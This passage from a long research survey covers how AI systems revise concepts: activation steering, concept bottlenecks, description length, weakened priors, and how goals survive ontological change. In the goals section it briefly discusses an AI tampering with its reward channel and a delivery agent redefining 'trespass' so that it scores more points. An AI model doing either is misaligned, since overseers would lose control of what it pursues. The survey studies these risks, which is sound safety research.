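They tested this on classifiers with 60 million weights and three tasks: naming the conference that published an AI paper, the party of a politician who wrote a tweet, and the newspaper that ran an article. The largest gain in accuracy was 19.2%, on a task the paper doesn't specify, and the average gains were much smaller. Gains tended to be larger when the training and test years were far apart.

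| Task | Average accuracy without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Conference | 83.8% | 85.9% |
| Party | 69.4% | 71.7% |
| Newspaper | 78.5% | 79.0% |

On the newspaper task, the best $\alpha$ was negative, which moves recent articles back towards the training period. Shin and colleagues explain this with two experiments, in which steering forwards helped when the share of each label had changed and steering backwards helped when the vocabulary had changed. Backward steering makes new text look more like the text the classifier was trained on, so its success is not evidence that the concept was updated.

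A little algebra shows why forward steering helps with label shift. If the model reads its answer directly from the steered layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, the scores become

$$W(h+\alpha v)+b=(Wh+b)+\alpha Wv.$$

The last term is the same for every input, so steering raises or lowers each label's score by a fixed amount. This is only approximate for real models, which do some further processing. A fixed shift is the right correction when Democrats write a larger share of the tweets than they used to. But suppose a model gives Jupiter a score of 5 for being a planet, Pluto 2 and Mercury 1, and calls anything above 0 a planet. Lowering every score by 2.5 removes Pluto but also Mercury. A fixed shift moves the threshold but can't change the order of the scores, so it can't apply a new criterion that ranks the cases differently. Lampinen and colleagues found that the effect of a steering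 direction can also reverse during a long conversation.

A more selective method, REMEDI, changes the activations for a single noun. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (2023) used it to add features to concepts, such as being used for chopping wood. Features that tend to go with the new one became much more likely, and unrelated features hardly changed. This is encouraging for both consequences and side effects, but the related features were only associations, whereas the number of planets follows by logic and arithmetic from Pluto's reclassification.

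### Layers with named concepts

A developer can avoid having to search for a concept by deciding in advance where the model will keep it. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts $c$ from the input $x$, then computes its answer from that list alone:

$$c=f(x),\qquad y=g(c).$$

A bird classifier might predict beak shape and wing colour before predicting the species. A person can read and correct these values. Correcting a wrong beak shape changes the predicted species and leaves the other concepts as they were.

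But the developers have to choose the list before training and supply labels for it. A classifier of celestial bodies built in 2005 might have included "orbits the Sun" and "is nearly round", but few people would have thought to include "has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". Without that entry, nobody could express the new definition by correcting values. Some versions add an unnamed entry for whatever the list leaves out. This makes the model more flexible, but people can't inspect or correct that entry in the same way.

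Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a dissertation posted online in 2025, tested whether named concepts help a simulated robot arm when its task suddenly changes. The robot uses a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. Balloch added a layer in which each entry represents whether a particular object, such as a mug, is present. Training minimised

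$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}},$$

where the second term rewards correct values for the named concepts and the third keeps their representations apart from the unnamed entry. On recordings of 90 tasks in which the arm picks up an object and puts it somewhere, the layer identified the concepts with 91.9% accuracy.

The robot then learned one task and had to adapt to another. With the named concepts, it adapted better than versions without concept labels when it had to grasp a different object or when something new blocked its path. When only the starting positions changed, it had no clear advantage, probably because the list had no location concepts. Concepts relevant to the new task changed more than the others. Weight editors lack this selectivity. But the robot never had to redefine a concept, such as what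 counts as a mug, so the experiment tested only whether it could keep its concepts when the task changed.

Another system in the same dissertation, WorldCloner, changes its knowledge even more locally. It describes a simple grid world with explicit rules, such as that a yellow key opens the door. If the door stops opening, WorldCloner can split or delete the failed rule after a single observation and keep the rest. In one test, deadly lava became safe and opened a shortcut. WorldCloner adapted in 83,000 steps, a standard learning algorithm took 139,000, and a neural world model called DreamerV2 never found the shortcut. The rules work only in small, predictable worlds whose features are already labelled. When WorldCloner learned that a different key opened the door, it relied on its designers' definition of a key.

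## When a concept should be redrawn

Most methods for changing a single concept start from a new version that a person has already chosen. A system that revised its own concepts would also have to decide when to revise a concept and how. It could extend the old concept to cover a new kind of case, split it in two, merge it with another concept, or drop it. Researchers have proposed several rules for deciding this, and most of the evidence for them comes from puzzles and proofs rather than from trained models.

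### Stretching a concept to fit a new case

In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected to a common way of building intelligent programs, which was to start them from descriptions that people had written by hand. They examined programs such as BACON, a model of scientific discovery, and the Structure-Mapping Engine, a model of analogy. In the published examples of the Structure-Mapping Engine, the descriptions were already in the right form for the program to find the analogy. The programmers had done most of the work by choosing which features of each situation mattered.

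One defence is that a separate module could supply the descriptions later. Chalmers and colleagues replied that perception can't be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle, because the right description of a situation depends on the context. Many analogy researchers disagree and think it is useful to study the matching step by itself.

Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed an alternative called Copycat, a program that builds its descriptions while it looks for the analogy. It solves puzzles about strings of letters. Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, gives the basic puzzle: if abc changes to abd, how should ijk change? Most people say ijl, because they see the change as "replace the rightmost letter by the next letter of the alphabet".

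Taken literally, the same rule changes iijjkk to iijjkl, which breaks up a pair. Most people instead answer iijjll, replacing the last group of letters. Their concept of a letter has slipped to a group of letters, which Mitchell calls conceptual slippage. Other puzzles require different slippages.

| abc becomes abd, so what does this become? | Literal answer | What slips | Answer after slippage |
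|---|---|---|---|
| iijjkk | iijjkl | "Letter" to "group of letters" | iijjll |
| kji | kjj | "Rightmost" to "leftmost" | lji |
| mrrjjj | mrrjjk | "Letter" to "group", and "next letter" to "next length" | mrrjjjj |
| xyz | None, since Z has no successor | "First" to "last", "rightmost" to "leftmost", "successor" to "predecessor" | wyz |

Copycat reaches such answers through many small pieces of code called codelets. According to *Overview of Copycat*, codelets working on iijjkk might first build the groups ii, jj and kk, then combine them into a larger group in which each member follows the one before it in the alphabet. At that level, iijjkk has the same structure as abc, but with groups instead of letters, so its last group, kk, corresponds to the last letter, c.

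Mitchell argues that every slippage should be possible, but that the program should consider unlikely ones only under pressure. A program that allowed every slippage at all times would never finish searching, and one that ruled some out in advance would miss the answer to mrrjjj, where nothing at first suggests counting. The pressure can come from structure that the literal rule ignores, such as the pairs in iijjkk, or from a dead end, such as the missing successor of Z. Similarly, if your car won't start, you might suspect that a neighbour cut the timing belt, but only after ruling out everything else.

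One answer, then, is to stretch a concept when its literal version fits the case badly and a nearby version fits it well. But Copycat starts every puzzle with the same concepts in the same state, so a slippage lasts only until the puzzle ends, much as a correction in a language model's context window lasts only as long as the context. Copycat is also open to a milder form of the objection that motivated it. In a review of Hofstadter's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, Burns (1995) mentions the potential criticism that each program's designer writes its codelets in advance.

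### Counting the cost of exceptions

A permanent revision needs some measure of whether the new concept is better than the old one over many cases. One candidate is the length of the shortest description that reproduces all the cases. Statisticians call this approach minimum description length. If $M$ is a set of rules and $D$ is the data, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(M)+L(D\mid M),$$

where $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to state the rules and $L(D\mid M)$ is the number needed to state whatever the rules don't predict.

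Suppose that stating a rule takes 20 bits and listing each exception to it takes 6. Three exceptions take 18 bits to list, fewer than a second rule would, so they should stay on the list. Once there are four or more, listing them takes at least 24 bits, so the concept should be split if one second rule covers them all.

Counting bits also shows when to merge, drop or amend a concept. For a time, ancient Greek astronomers had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, which are both Venus. Encoding two concepts takes 40 bits, while encoding one concept and a 6-bit note that the object appears at both ends of the night takes 26, so the two should be merged. A concept that covers only three cases saves 18 bits but takes 20 to encode, so it should be dropped. If the new cases differ from the old ones in a single respect, as groups differ from letters, amending the old rule might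 take 5 bits, fewer than a new rule would need.

Description length also gives some protection against instability. A single mislabelled case takes 6 bits to encode and doesn't change the rules, and four unrelated mistakes don't justify a second rule unless some rule covers them all. But description length favours regularities whether or not they are true. If hundreds of web pages copy the same false claim, a short rule will describe the pattern.

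The result also depends on the language used to write the rules, because the language determines how long each rule is. The 2006 definition of a planet, for example, is shorter in a language that already has a word for "has cleared its orbit" than in one where that condition has to be spelled out.

### Concepts that compete to describe experience

In *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, Zhengmian Hu (2025) developed the idea into a general theory of how concepts form and change, and gave Pluto as an example of a concept's boundary moving. The theory measures length by Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a string of bits $x$. $K(x\mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when it can also read $y$. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly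 have high complexity because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list of results.

Hu treats everything a system has experienced as one long string $I$, and a concept as a part of it. The parts have to fit together in a way that Hu calls a determination, which means that anyone who has all the pieces but one can work out the missing one. For two concepts $P_1$ and $P_2$, the conditions are

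$$K(I\mid P_1,P_2)\approx 0,\qquad K(P_1\mid I,P_2)\approx 0,\qquad K(P_2\mid I,P_1)\approx 0.$$

The sign $\approx$ allows a small error that grows with the logarithm of the complexities involved. Suppose $I$ is a catalogue of bodies in the solar system, $P_1$ contains the entries for planets, and $P_2$ contains the rest, with each entry stored alongside its position in the catalogue. The two parts together determine the catalogue, and the catalogue together with either part determines the other part. This requirement ties a concept to the data, so the concept cannot be merely a label.

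There are many ways to divide a catalogue, and most of them are useless. Hu compares them by their excess information,

$$\Delta=K(P_1)+K(P_2)-K(I),$$

which is the extra length that comes from describing the parts separately. If the catalogue takes 1,000 bits and the parts take 400 and 650, the excess is 50 bits. Some of the excess is information that both parts contain, so that one pays for it twice. The rest is information in the parts that wasn't in the catalogue at all. A natural division should have little of either.

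Now suppose that a new body $X$ turns up. Hu describes what follows as a competition, in which each concept offers to absorb $X$ and the one that can describe it more briefly gets it. Let $P_1'$ be the first concept enlarged to include $X$, and $P_2'$ the second. The choice is between two totals,

$$K(P_1')+K(P_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad K(P_1)+K(P_2').$$

Suppose the planets take 300 bits to describe and the small icy bodies beyond Neptune take 500. Adding Eris to the planets raises their figure to 340, for a total of 840 bits. Adding it to the icy bodies raises theirs to 515, for a total of 815, so Eris belongs with the icy bodies. $X$ may also be something that a concept already contains, such as Pluto, so the same comparison can be used to reconsider an earlier classification. Repeated comparisons can make a concept grow or shrink, and in Hu's account they can also split or merge concepts.

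When concepts are separated by an explicit boundary, the comparison includes a second term for the boundary's complexity. A new case may then be assigned to a concept that describes it slightly less well, if including it in the better-fitting concept would require a much more complicated boundary.

Hu proves several results about this framework.

- Some sets of parts don't form a determination until one adds a further string. The shortest string that will do has about the length needed to recover the hardest part from the others. If three parts need 5, 8 and 3 extra bits, a string of about 8 bits serves for all of them, where separate instructions would take 16.
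- The difference between two competing totals depends only on how briefly one can describe $X$ with the help of each concept, before and after enlargement. A system therefore doesn't have to measure the whole of each concept again whenever something new arrives.
- The rearrangement that moves material from one concept to another isn't always possible. Hu constructs a counterexample from arithmetic with prime numbers.
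- A short hint can pick out only a division with low excess information. This would help to explain how people learn a concept such as "guacamole" from a handful of examples.

These theorems hold whatever the data, but they don't show that concepts with low excess information are ones anyone would want. As Hu acknowledges, putting all of experience into one concept and nothing into the other gives an excess of almost zero. Hu replies that such a division wouldn't last, because a competing concept would soon describe some of the data more briefly. The theorems don't cover this argument, which depends on which methods of description the system has.

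The larger obstacle is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. The length of any program that prints $x$ is an upper limit on $K(x)$, but there is no general way to prove that a program is the shortest. A case might be excluded from a concept only because nobody has found the best way to describe it. Hu accepts this and compares the shortest descriptions found so far, so every decision is open to revision when someone finds a better method.

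The theorems hold only up to an error of an unspecified constant times the logarithm of the concept's description length. For a billion-bit description, the logarithm is about 30 bits, and an error of that size would make the 25-bit advantage that decided the case of Eris unreliable. Hu suggests moving a case only when the advantage is larger than the expected error, so the theory is better suited to large groups of cases than to a single disputed one.

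For text, Hu proposes using a language model to measure length. If the model gives each word-piece $x_t$ the probability $p(x_t\mid c,x_{<t})$ after a context $c$ and the earlier pieces, then the text takes

$$L(x\mid c)=-\sum_t\log_2 p(x_t\mid c,x_{<t})$$

bits. Ten pieces with a probability of one eighth each take 30 bits. To sort a collection of texts into groups, a program would start with a random assignment, put samples from each group in the model's context, and move every text to the group whose samples make it shortest to describe. It would repeat this until nothing moved. In a second version, each group has its own LoRA adapter, which trains on the texts the group currently holds.

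The paper reports no experiments with either procedure. Hu notes that k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each data point to the nearest cluster, is a very simple case of the same competition. Related methods therefore already work, but none has redrawn a concept inside a trained language model.

The language-model version may also be biased toward outdated concepts. A model with a 2005 cutoff was trained on thousands of lists in which Pluto follows Neptune. It will therefore predict a text about Pluto easily after texts about planets, which will bias the measurement toward the old grouping. Training the adapters on recent text might reduce this bias, but someone would have to test it.

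### How strongly to hold a concept

Another approach is to set how much contrary evidence a concept should withstand before it is redrawn. In statistics, a prior is what a learner believes before seeing new evidence. Two learners with the same belief can respond very differently to that evidence if their priors differ in strength.

Suppose two learners each believe with a confidence of 0.9 that the next case will fit their concept. The first learner's belief has the weight of 100 past cases, 90 of which fitted, and the second's has the weight of 10, of which 9 fitted. Both then see 20 cases that don't fit. If a belief $p$ has the weight of $w$ cases, then after $n$ contrary cases it becomes

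$$\frac{wp}{w+n}.$$

The first learner's estimate is now $90/120=0.75$, which still favors the old concept, while the second's is $9/30=0.30$, which no longer does. It takes 81 contrary cases in total to bring the first estimate below one half, but only 9 for the second.

We can't judge which learner is more rational without knowing where the 20 cases came from. If the world has changed, the second learner has adapted and the first is close to rigid. If the cases are mistakes, or one user repeating a claim, the first was right to resist and the second is unstable. A weaker prior makes a learner absorb both corrections and errors more easily. Similarly, Llama3-8B readily accepted both true news and false evidence in tests by Sun and colleagues.

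In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (2025), Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues recommend weaker priors to make advanced AI safer. They draw on the Buddhist idea of emptiness, which holds that nothing has a fixed essence. On this view, an AI system should treat all its concepts, beliefs and goals as provisional, because they are approximate representations that depend on context. They worry that a system could otherwise become fixed on one goal or value and be unable to respond to anything that counts against it.

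They write the proposal in the terms of active inference, a theory that describes perception and action as ways of reducing errors of prediction. The system chooses beliefs $q(s)$ about the state of the world $s$ so as to minimise

$$F=\int q(s)\log\frac{q(s)}{p(o\mid s)\,p(s)^{\alpha}}\,ds,$$

where $o$ is what the system observes, $p(o\mid s)$ is how likely that observation is in each state, and $p(s)$ is the prior. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the prior counts. At $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at $\alpha=0$ the prior has no effect.

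The two learners show what $\alpha$ does. Let $\theta$ be the share of cases that fit the concept. The first learner's prior can be written as a curve proportional to $\theta^{90}(1-\theta)^{10}$, which peaks at 0.9. With $\alpha=0.1$ it becomes $\theta^{9}(1-\theta)$, the second learner's prior. This prior still peaks at 0.9 but has a tenth of the weight.

A single low value of $\alpha$ would loosen everything at once, including well-supported beliefs that are unlikely to change. Laukkonen and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that the system should learn how strongly to commit to its priors. They also link emptiness to impermanence, the belief that patterns in the world don't last. A learner that expects frequent change should give more weight to recent evidence. This makes sense for facts such as who is prime minister but not for the rules of arithmetic, so the system would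 need to learn a separate rate of change for each subject. They don't explain how a large language model would do this. Their proposal also applies to goals, which raises separate safety questions.

A small test of the general approach changed the prompts given to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o answered 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of requests that invite harmful answers, such as advice on attacking someone's moral character. One version of the prompt added that "all beliefs, goals, and conceptual frameworks are provisional". GPT-4o also graded the answers from 0 to 100.

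| Prompt | Average score | Significance of the difference from the plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 59.42 | |
| Emptiness | 64.65 | p = 0.19 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.86 | p < 0.001 |
| Emptiness and three other principles | 74.71 | p < 0.001 |

The emptiness prompt scored 5.23 points above the plain request, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers compared the scores as though each prompt had been tested on different requests, but all were tested on the same 100, so a paired comparison might have detected a smaller effect. In "prior relaxation", the model was asked to write down its biases and the beliefs it might hold too tightly before answering. It did better, but it was also asked to consider what harm its answer could do, which may explain much of the improvement on a test of harmful requests.

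The test doesn't measure concept revision. No item gave the model evidence against something it believed, so a model that never revised anything could have scored 100. Responses earned marks for avoiding harm, refusing clearly, showing empathy and similar qualities. A tenth of the score was for acknowledging uncertainty, and the emptiness prompt included an instruction to do this. Laukkonen and colleagues say that such benchmarks mostly measure outward behaviour rather than how flexibly a system updates its beliefs, and they call for new tests of a system's willingness to revise.

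Such a test could add the emptiness prompt to the earlier checks for rigid and unstable concepts. The prompt would be useful if it made a model with an old concept of a planet more likely to accept the astronomers' resolution without making it more likely to agree with a user who insists on seven planets. If both became more likely, the prompt would only have made the model easier to persuade.

### Redrawing the concept of a planet

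A learner that counts cases handles the 2006 vote badly, because the vote replaced the criterion for a planet and the learner counts it as one more example. The same difficulty arises with elastic weight consolidation. Counting the resolution as a single contrary case would lower the first learner's confidence from 0.9 to 0.89 and the second's to 0.82, so both would still call Pluto a planet. If the priors were weak enough for this document to overturn them, any other document could overturn them too.

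Description length does better, provided the texts have dates. Older books call Pluto a planet and newer ones don't, and the shortest summary of both is a pair of rules, one for texts before August 2006 and one for texts after. With the code lengths used above, four or more newer texts would be enough for the second rule to shorten the total description. The old rule stays because it is still needed to describe the older books, and a model that learned both could answer questions about what astronomers believed in 1990 as well as what they say now.

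Slippage helps with a different part of the problem, extending a definition to new cases. The IAU wrote its definition of a planet for our solar system, and the first condition mentions the Sun. To apply it to the planets of other stars, a reader has to let "the Sun" slip to "the star it orbits", much as "letter" slips to "group of letters".

All of this assumes that the astronomers' new concept is the one to learn. In *Moons Are Planets*, Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021) argue that the new concept has been bad for science. They are mostly planetary scientists, with a stake in the dispute, and they spent five years studying how astronomers have used the word "planet" since Galileo. They conclude that astronomers counted moons as planets from the early seventeenth century until the 1920s. Galileo relied on this category when he compared the Moon's surface with the Earth's to argue that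 they were the same kind of body, and therefore that the Earth could be a planet that moves like the others. In their account, the idea that planets are few and orderly, and that moons aren't among them, came from the wider nineteenth-century public.

They make four objections to the IAU's definition.

- It doesn't match the way planetary scientists use the word in their research.
- Its writers were in a hurry, so it is imprecise and covers only one solar system.
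- Scientists revise their categories as their theories improve, and a vote by an official body interferes with that.
- It teaches the public that scientists settle such questions by voting, which could weaken trust in science.

Part of this criticism is that a naming problem triggered the revision. The IAU had a procedure for naming small bodies but none for planets, and its leaders thought they had to decide whether Eris was a planet or a small body before anyone could name it. Metzger and colleagues say that the IAU should have changed the naming procedure instead. They also report that its leaders kept the first proposal secret until the assembly, although the rules required them to circulate it months ahead. A group led by specialists in orbits then wrote a replacement in about four days. Only a little over 400 members were still there to vote, and witnesses disagree about whether the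 majority was large or narrow.

Metzger and colleagues would group bodies by their geology instead. In their view, planets are alike in developing complex surfaces and interiors, and in at least one case life, whatever they orbit. Pluto and the large moons would then count as planets. They also report the opposing view of Brown, who wrote in 2008 that scientists can set out the options but have no scientific reason to prefer one, so the choice is cultural.

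Hu's competition can help examine this disagreement. Titan, the largest moon of Saturn, has a thick atmosphere and lakes of liquid methane. Suppose that describing its orbit takes 10 bits using what we know about moons and 30 using what we know about planets. Judged by its orbit alone, Titan is a moon. Now suppose that describing its surface and weather takes another 200 bits using moons and 150 using planets. The total is then 210 bits for moons and 180 for planets, so Titan counts as a planet. These numbers are invented, but they show that the winner can depend on which facts we want to describe. Brown is right that the method can't choose those facts for us. But once a group of scientists has chosen them, some concepts describe them better than others, which supports Metzger and colleagues' claim that the choice of concept isn't purely cultural.

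Following official usage and improving a concept can therefore lead to different revisions. Most writing about planets since 2006 follows the IAU, so a language model trained on it can predict that text more easily by learning the official definition, even if a different grouping would explain more about the bodies. A pupil preparing for an exam needs the official usage, but a geologist comparing Titan with Mars may find the broader concept more useful.

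Scientific and everyday concepts can exist side by side, as they do for "fruit", which includes green beans for a botanist but not for a cook. Metzger and colleagues regard both uses as valid for their own purposes, although they want scientists to abandon the IAU's definition of "planet". A model could keep both concepts of a planet if it could tell from a question which one the person needs.

This also affects how a tester should decide whether a concept is rigid. The IAU's resolution is conclusive evidence about how many planets the IAU recognises, but much weaker evidence about which bodies scientists should group together. A model that is given the resolution and still answers nine for the official number has failed to update. If it answers eight and adds an argument that Titan and Pluto should count too, it has updated, and its argument is the same as that of Metzger and colleagues.

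## Goals and safety tests that depend on concepts that change

Revising the concept of a planet changes little except answers about astronomy. But people use concepts such as "harm", "consent" and "private property" to tell machines what to do, so revising one of those can change how a machine acts. Some researchers therefore worry that a system could lose its goal when it improves its concepts. Others worry about systems that never revise the moral and social categories they learned from their training data.

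### How a better model can undo a goal

The worry about lost goals comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is the set of states and objects in a system's model of the world. If programmers define a goal using one ontology and the system later replaces it with a more accurate one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, a system's goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the system then adopts a model based on quantum physics, that model may not contain atoms as distinct objects.

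The argument has four steps.

1. People state goals in concepts.
2. A system that learns revises its concepts.
3. An old concept may have no unique counterpart among the new ones.
4. After a revision, the goal may therefore no longer determine what the system should do.

Suppose a delivery system loses 10 points whenever it enters private land without permission, and its model of the world contains only public roads and private land. Its owners then make it able to fly, and its model begins to distinguish the ground of a property from the air high above it. The old state "on private land" has split in two, and the penalty could apply to both new states or only to the ground. If the system loses 4 points for time by taking the road and 1 by flying over private land, the road is better if the penalty applies to both states, and flying is better if it applies only to the ground.

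| | Road | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty covers the ground and the air | −4 | −11 |
| Penalty covers only the ground | −4 | −1 |

Both readings fit every case the programmers had in mind, because nothing flew when they wrote the rule.

De Blanc's solution is to translate the goal. Let $U(o)$ be the value of an old state $o$, and let $\phi(o\mid s)$ be the probability that a new state $s$ corresponds to it. The value of the new state is then

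$$U'(s)=\sum_o \phi(o\mid s)\,U(o).$$

The method looks for the $\phi$ and the similar map in the other direction that best let each model reproduce the other's predictions about actions and sensor readings. If the delivery system senses only latitude and longitude, the air above a property will probably match "private land" and carry the full penalty. The result depends on what the system can sense and do, not on why people object to trespassers.

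De Blanc tested this on a simulated agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and learns that there are five. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The best of ten searches for a map correctly gave the new right end a value of 1 and every other position 0. But this goal was easy, because the agent can see when it has reached the end. The same map matches the new middle position to each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the new second position would have been worth 1 and the middle one 0.503, even though only one position met the original goal. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

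### Objections to the argument

One way to avoid the problem is to define a goal by the system's inputs, which stay the same when its concepts change. For example, a system could maximise the numbers it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this because the numbers only stand in for what people want, and the system might tamper with the channel.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes writing a description of the relevant objects and letting the system find whatever matches it in the model it has learned. The system can repeat the search when its model changes, so the goal survives many revisions. The description still consists of concepts, though. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by writing the value of a course of events $\xi$ as a weighted sum,

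$$G(\xi)=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega,$$

where $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is the extent to which feature $\omega$ is present and $R_\omega$ is how good or bad that feature is. For the delivery system, $R$ is −10 for being on private land, but the formula gives no total for a flight until someone decides how far a flight has that feature.

Developers could instead stop a system from revising its concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on how advanced AI might represent the world, calls this locking an ontology. It asks whether learning in general requires forming new concepts, in which case locking would limit what the system could learn. Freezing a language model's weights partly locks its ontology, but developers eventually replace the model and must then carry the goal over to its successor.

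The claim that old concepts lack unique counterparts is also too strong for many concepts. According to the same essay, everyday concepts such as dogs and tables will probably keep their counterparts in more advanced systems. This is much less certain for theoretical concepts, because physics has changed far more since ancient Greece than the concept of a dog has.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when a concept in one model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. Their result concerns two separate parts of what a system observes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two distant regions of a gas in equilibrium. The temperature explains everything the regions have in common, so once we know it, the details of one region give no further information about the other. We can also work out the temperature from either region alone. A concept that meets both conditions is a natural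 latent. If a second model makes the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and its own concepts also explain everything they have in common, then those concepts determine the temperature. No weaker condition gives this guarantee, and the guarantee holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

The theorem requires the two models to make the same predictions about those observations, but systems often revise their concepts because the old predictions were wrong. It also guarantees only that the old concept can be recovered. For example, the delivery system can still work out from its coordinates whether it is within a property's boundaries, but it also has to determine whether the rule applies to flights.

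Some evidence suggests that concepts in one language model have counterparts in others. *SharedSAE* (2026) fitted one dictionary of features to four models, and a single label suited all four for 88 of the 90 features examined. Strengthening the same feature pushed every model towards the same concept. But the features' effects on the models' outputs were far from identical, so two models can represent the same concept and use it differently. The study compared separate models, so it provides only indirect evidence about one model before and after a revision.

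Most revisions to concepts don't affect goals. A child who learns that a taller glass doesn't always hold more juice doesn't need to reconsider any values. Even the delivery system has no difficulty if the road is faster, since both readings of its goal then lead it to take the road. A goal becomes ambiguous only when its possible readings lead to different actions. Capable systems may meet such cases more often, because they can find unusual options and change the world around them. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that a goal such as human flourishing has to extend at least adequately to any strange future an AI could bring about.

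### What the old concept was for

In 2015 Kaj Sotala proposed settling these cases by looking at what a concept was for. On Sotala's account, concepts are tools for obtaining rewards, so a learner groups situations together when they have similar value to it. When a new distinction appears, the learner should redraw the old concept in whatever way best serves what it already valued.

In one of Sotala's examples, people had to decide after aircraft arrived whether landowners controlled the air above their property. A plane that flies high enough doesn't harm the owner, and flying would be almost impossible if pilots needed permission from everyone below. By this reasoning, the delivery system may fly. Similarly, a physicist who learns that location isn't fundamental in quantum theory still doesn't step out of a sixth-floor window, because the fall would be just as harmful.

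But people can disagree about a concept's purpose. Some landowners presumably valued complete control of their property more than other people's convenience. Letting the delivery system decide also creates a conflict of interest, because it scores more points if flying doesn't count as trespass. Sotala suggests defining the reward over the old model, which would discourage a system from redefining its terms to score more points. But the delivery system's old model contains nothing about flying, so it can't settle whether flying is trespass.

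### Listing the readings and asking

Armstrong calls the breakdown of old concepts "model splintering" and the work of extending them "concept extrapolation". In his approach, the system finds the possible extensions of a concept before it chooses among them. A concept may have one obvious extension or several. Temperature, for example, became both a quantity in physics and the subject of research on how hot things feel. If the extensions imply different actions, the system can act cautiously or ask a person.

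A system could interpret any training set in endless ways, so it needs a way to pick out the relevant interpretations. Armstrong describes a classifier trained on images that show either two zeros or two ones, with one digit above the other. It could rely on the top digit, the bottom digit or any single curve in either. If it later sees unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it can infer that the top and bottom digits are separate features, and that it should ask which of them matters.

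*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach in a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same rewards. In the new levels, the coin was in random places. From recordings of 50 of these levels, without any rewards, the algorithm produced both goals as candidates. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For another version, a person could choose between two pictures, each showing success under one of the goals, and the agent then trained on the chosen goal.

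| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves, always to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of both goals | 65.42% |
| Goal chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The standard agent did little better than one that moved right at random. A single answer from a person helped considerably, though the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard for others to judge whether it would work outside one game with two candidate goals. A simpler remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in a level. But designers can vary the training in this way only if they foresee that the coin might not always be at the right-hand wall.

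Averaging the readings is also not very cautious, because it can lead a system to choose an action that one reading forbids. The delivery system drives because the road averages −4 and a flight averages −6, but if the road averaged −8, it would take the forbidden flight. Judging each option by its worst score would keep it on the road, since the flight's worst score is −11, but a system that did this for every conceivable reading might never act.

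Opposite readings are worse still because they allow no compromise. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, imagined a person who wants a high bank balance until some unrelated number reaches a certain size, and a low one after that. Armstrong answered that the system should ignore such a reversal unless the person's behaviour suggests it. That seems right, but it relies on human judgement about which changes in the world are relevant.

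### Moral concepts that go out of date

A cautious system that keeps its old concept until someone tells it otherwise can also do harm when the concept is moral or social. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) warns of "value-lock", in which technology built on language models entrenches "older, less-inclusive understandings". Social movements often work by changing how people describe things, and a model trained before the change goes on using the earlier descriptions. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and revisited articles about earlier incidents. The #MeToo movement changed what many people regard as sexually inappropriate. A moderation system trained before that change might keep approving messages that its users now consider harassment.

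This is an argument about a risk, with no measurement of how often it happens. More frequent retraining would reduce the risk, but only for changes that appear in the new data. Bender and colleagues point out that the media often ignore peaceful protest, so a movement can change many people's views but barely appear in a training set.

Retraining could even make entrenchment worse if the new data reflects the model's own influence. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled a group of $N-1$ users and one AI system that learn from each other. The system gives each user's opinion a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the system's a weight of $\lambda_2$. Users take its answers as independent evidence, although these partly repeat what they told it earlier. If

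$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1,$$

the group becomes ever more confident in a false belief. Otherwise, it converges on the truth. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, well above the threshold. At 0.05 it is 0.25.

Qiu and colleagues also analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT. The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. By their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary. A narrower range of topics is also a much weaker effect than a fixed false belief, and people may have settled on the uses that suited them.

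### Who may authorise a revision

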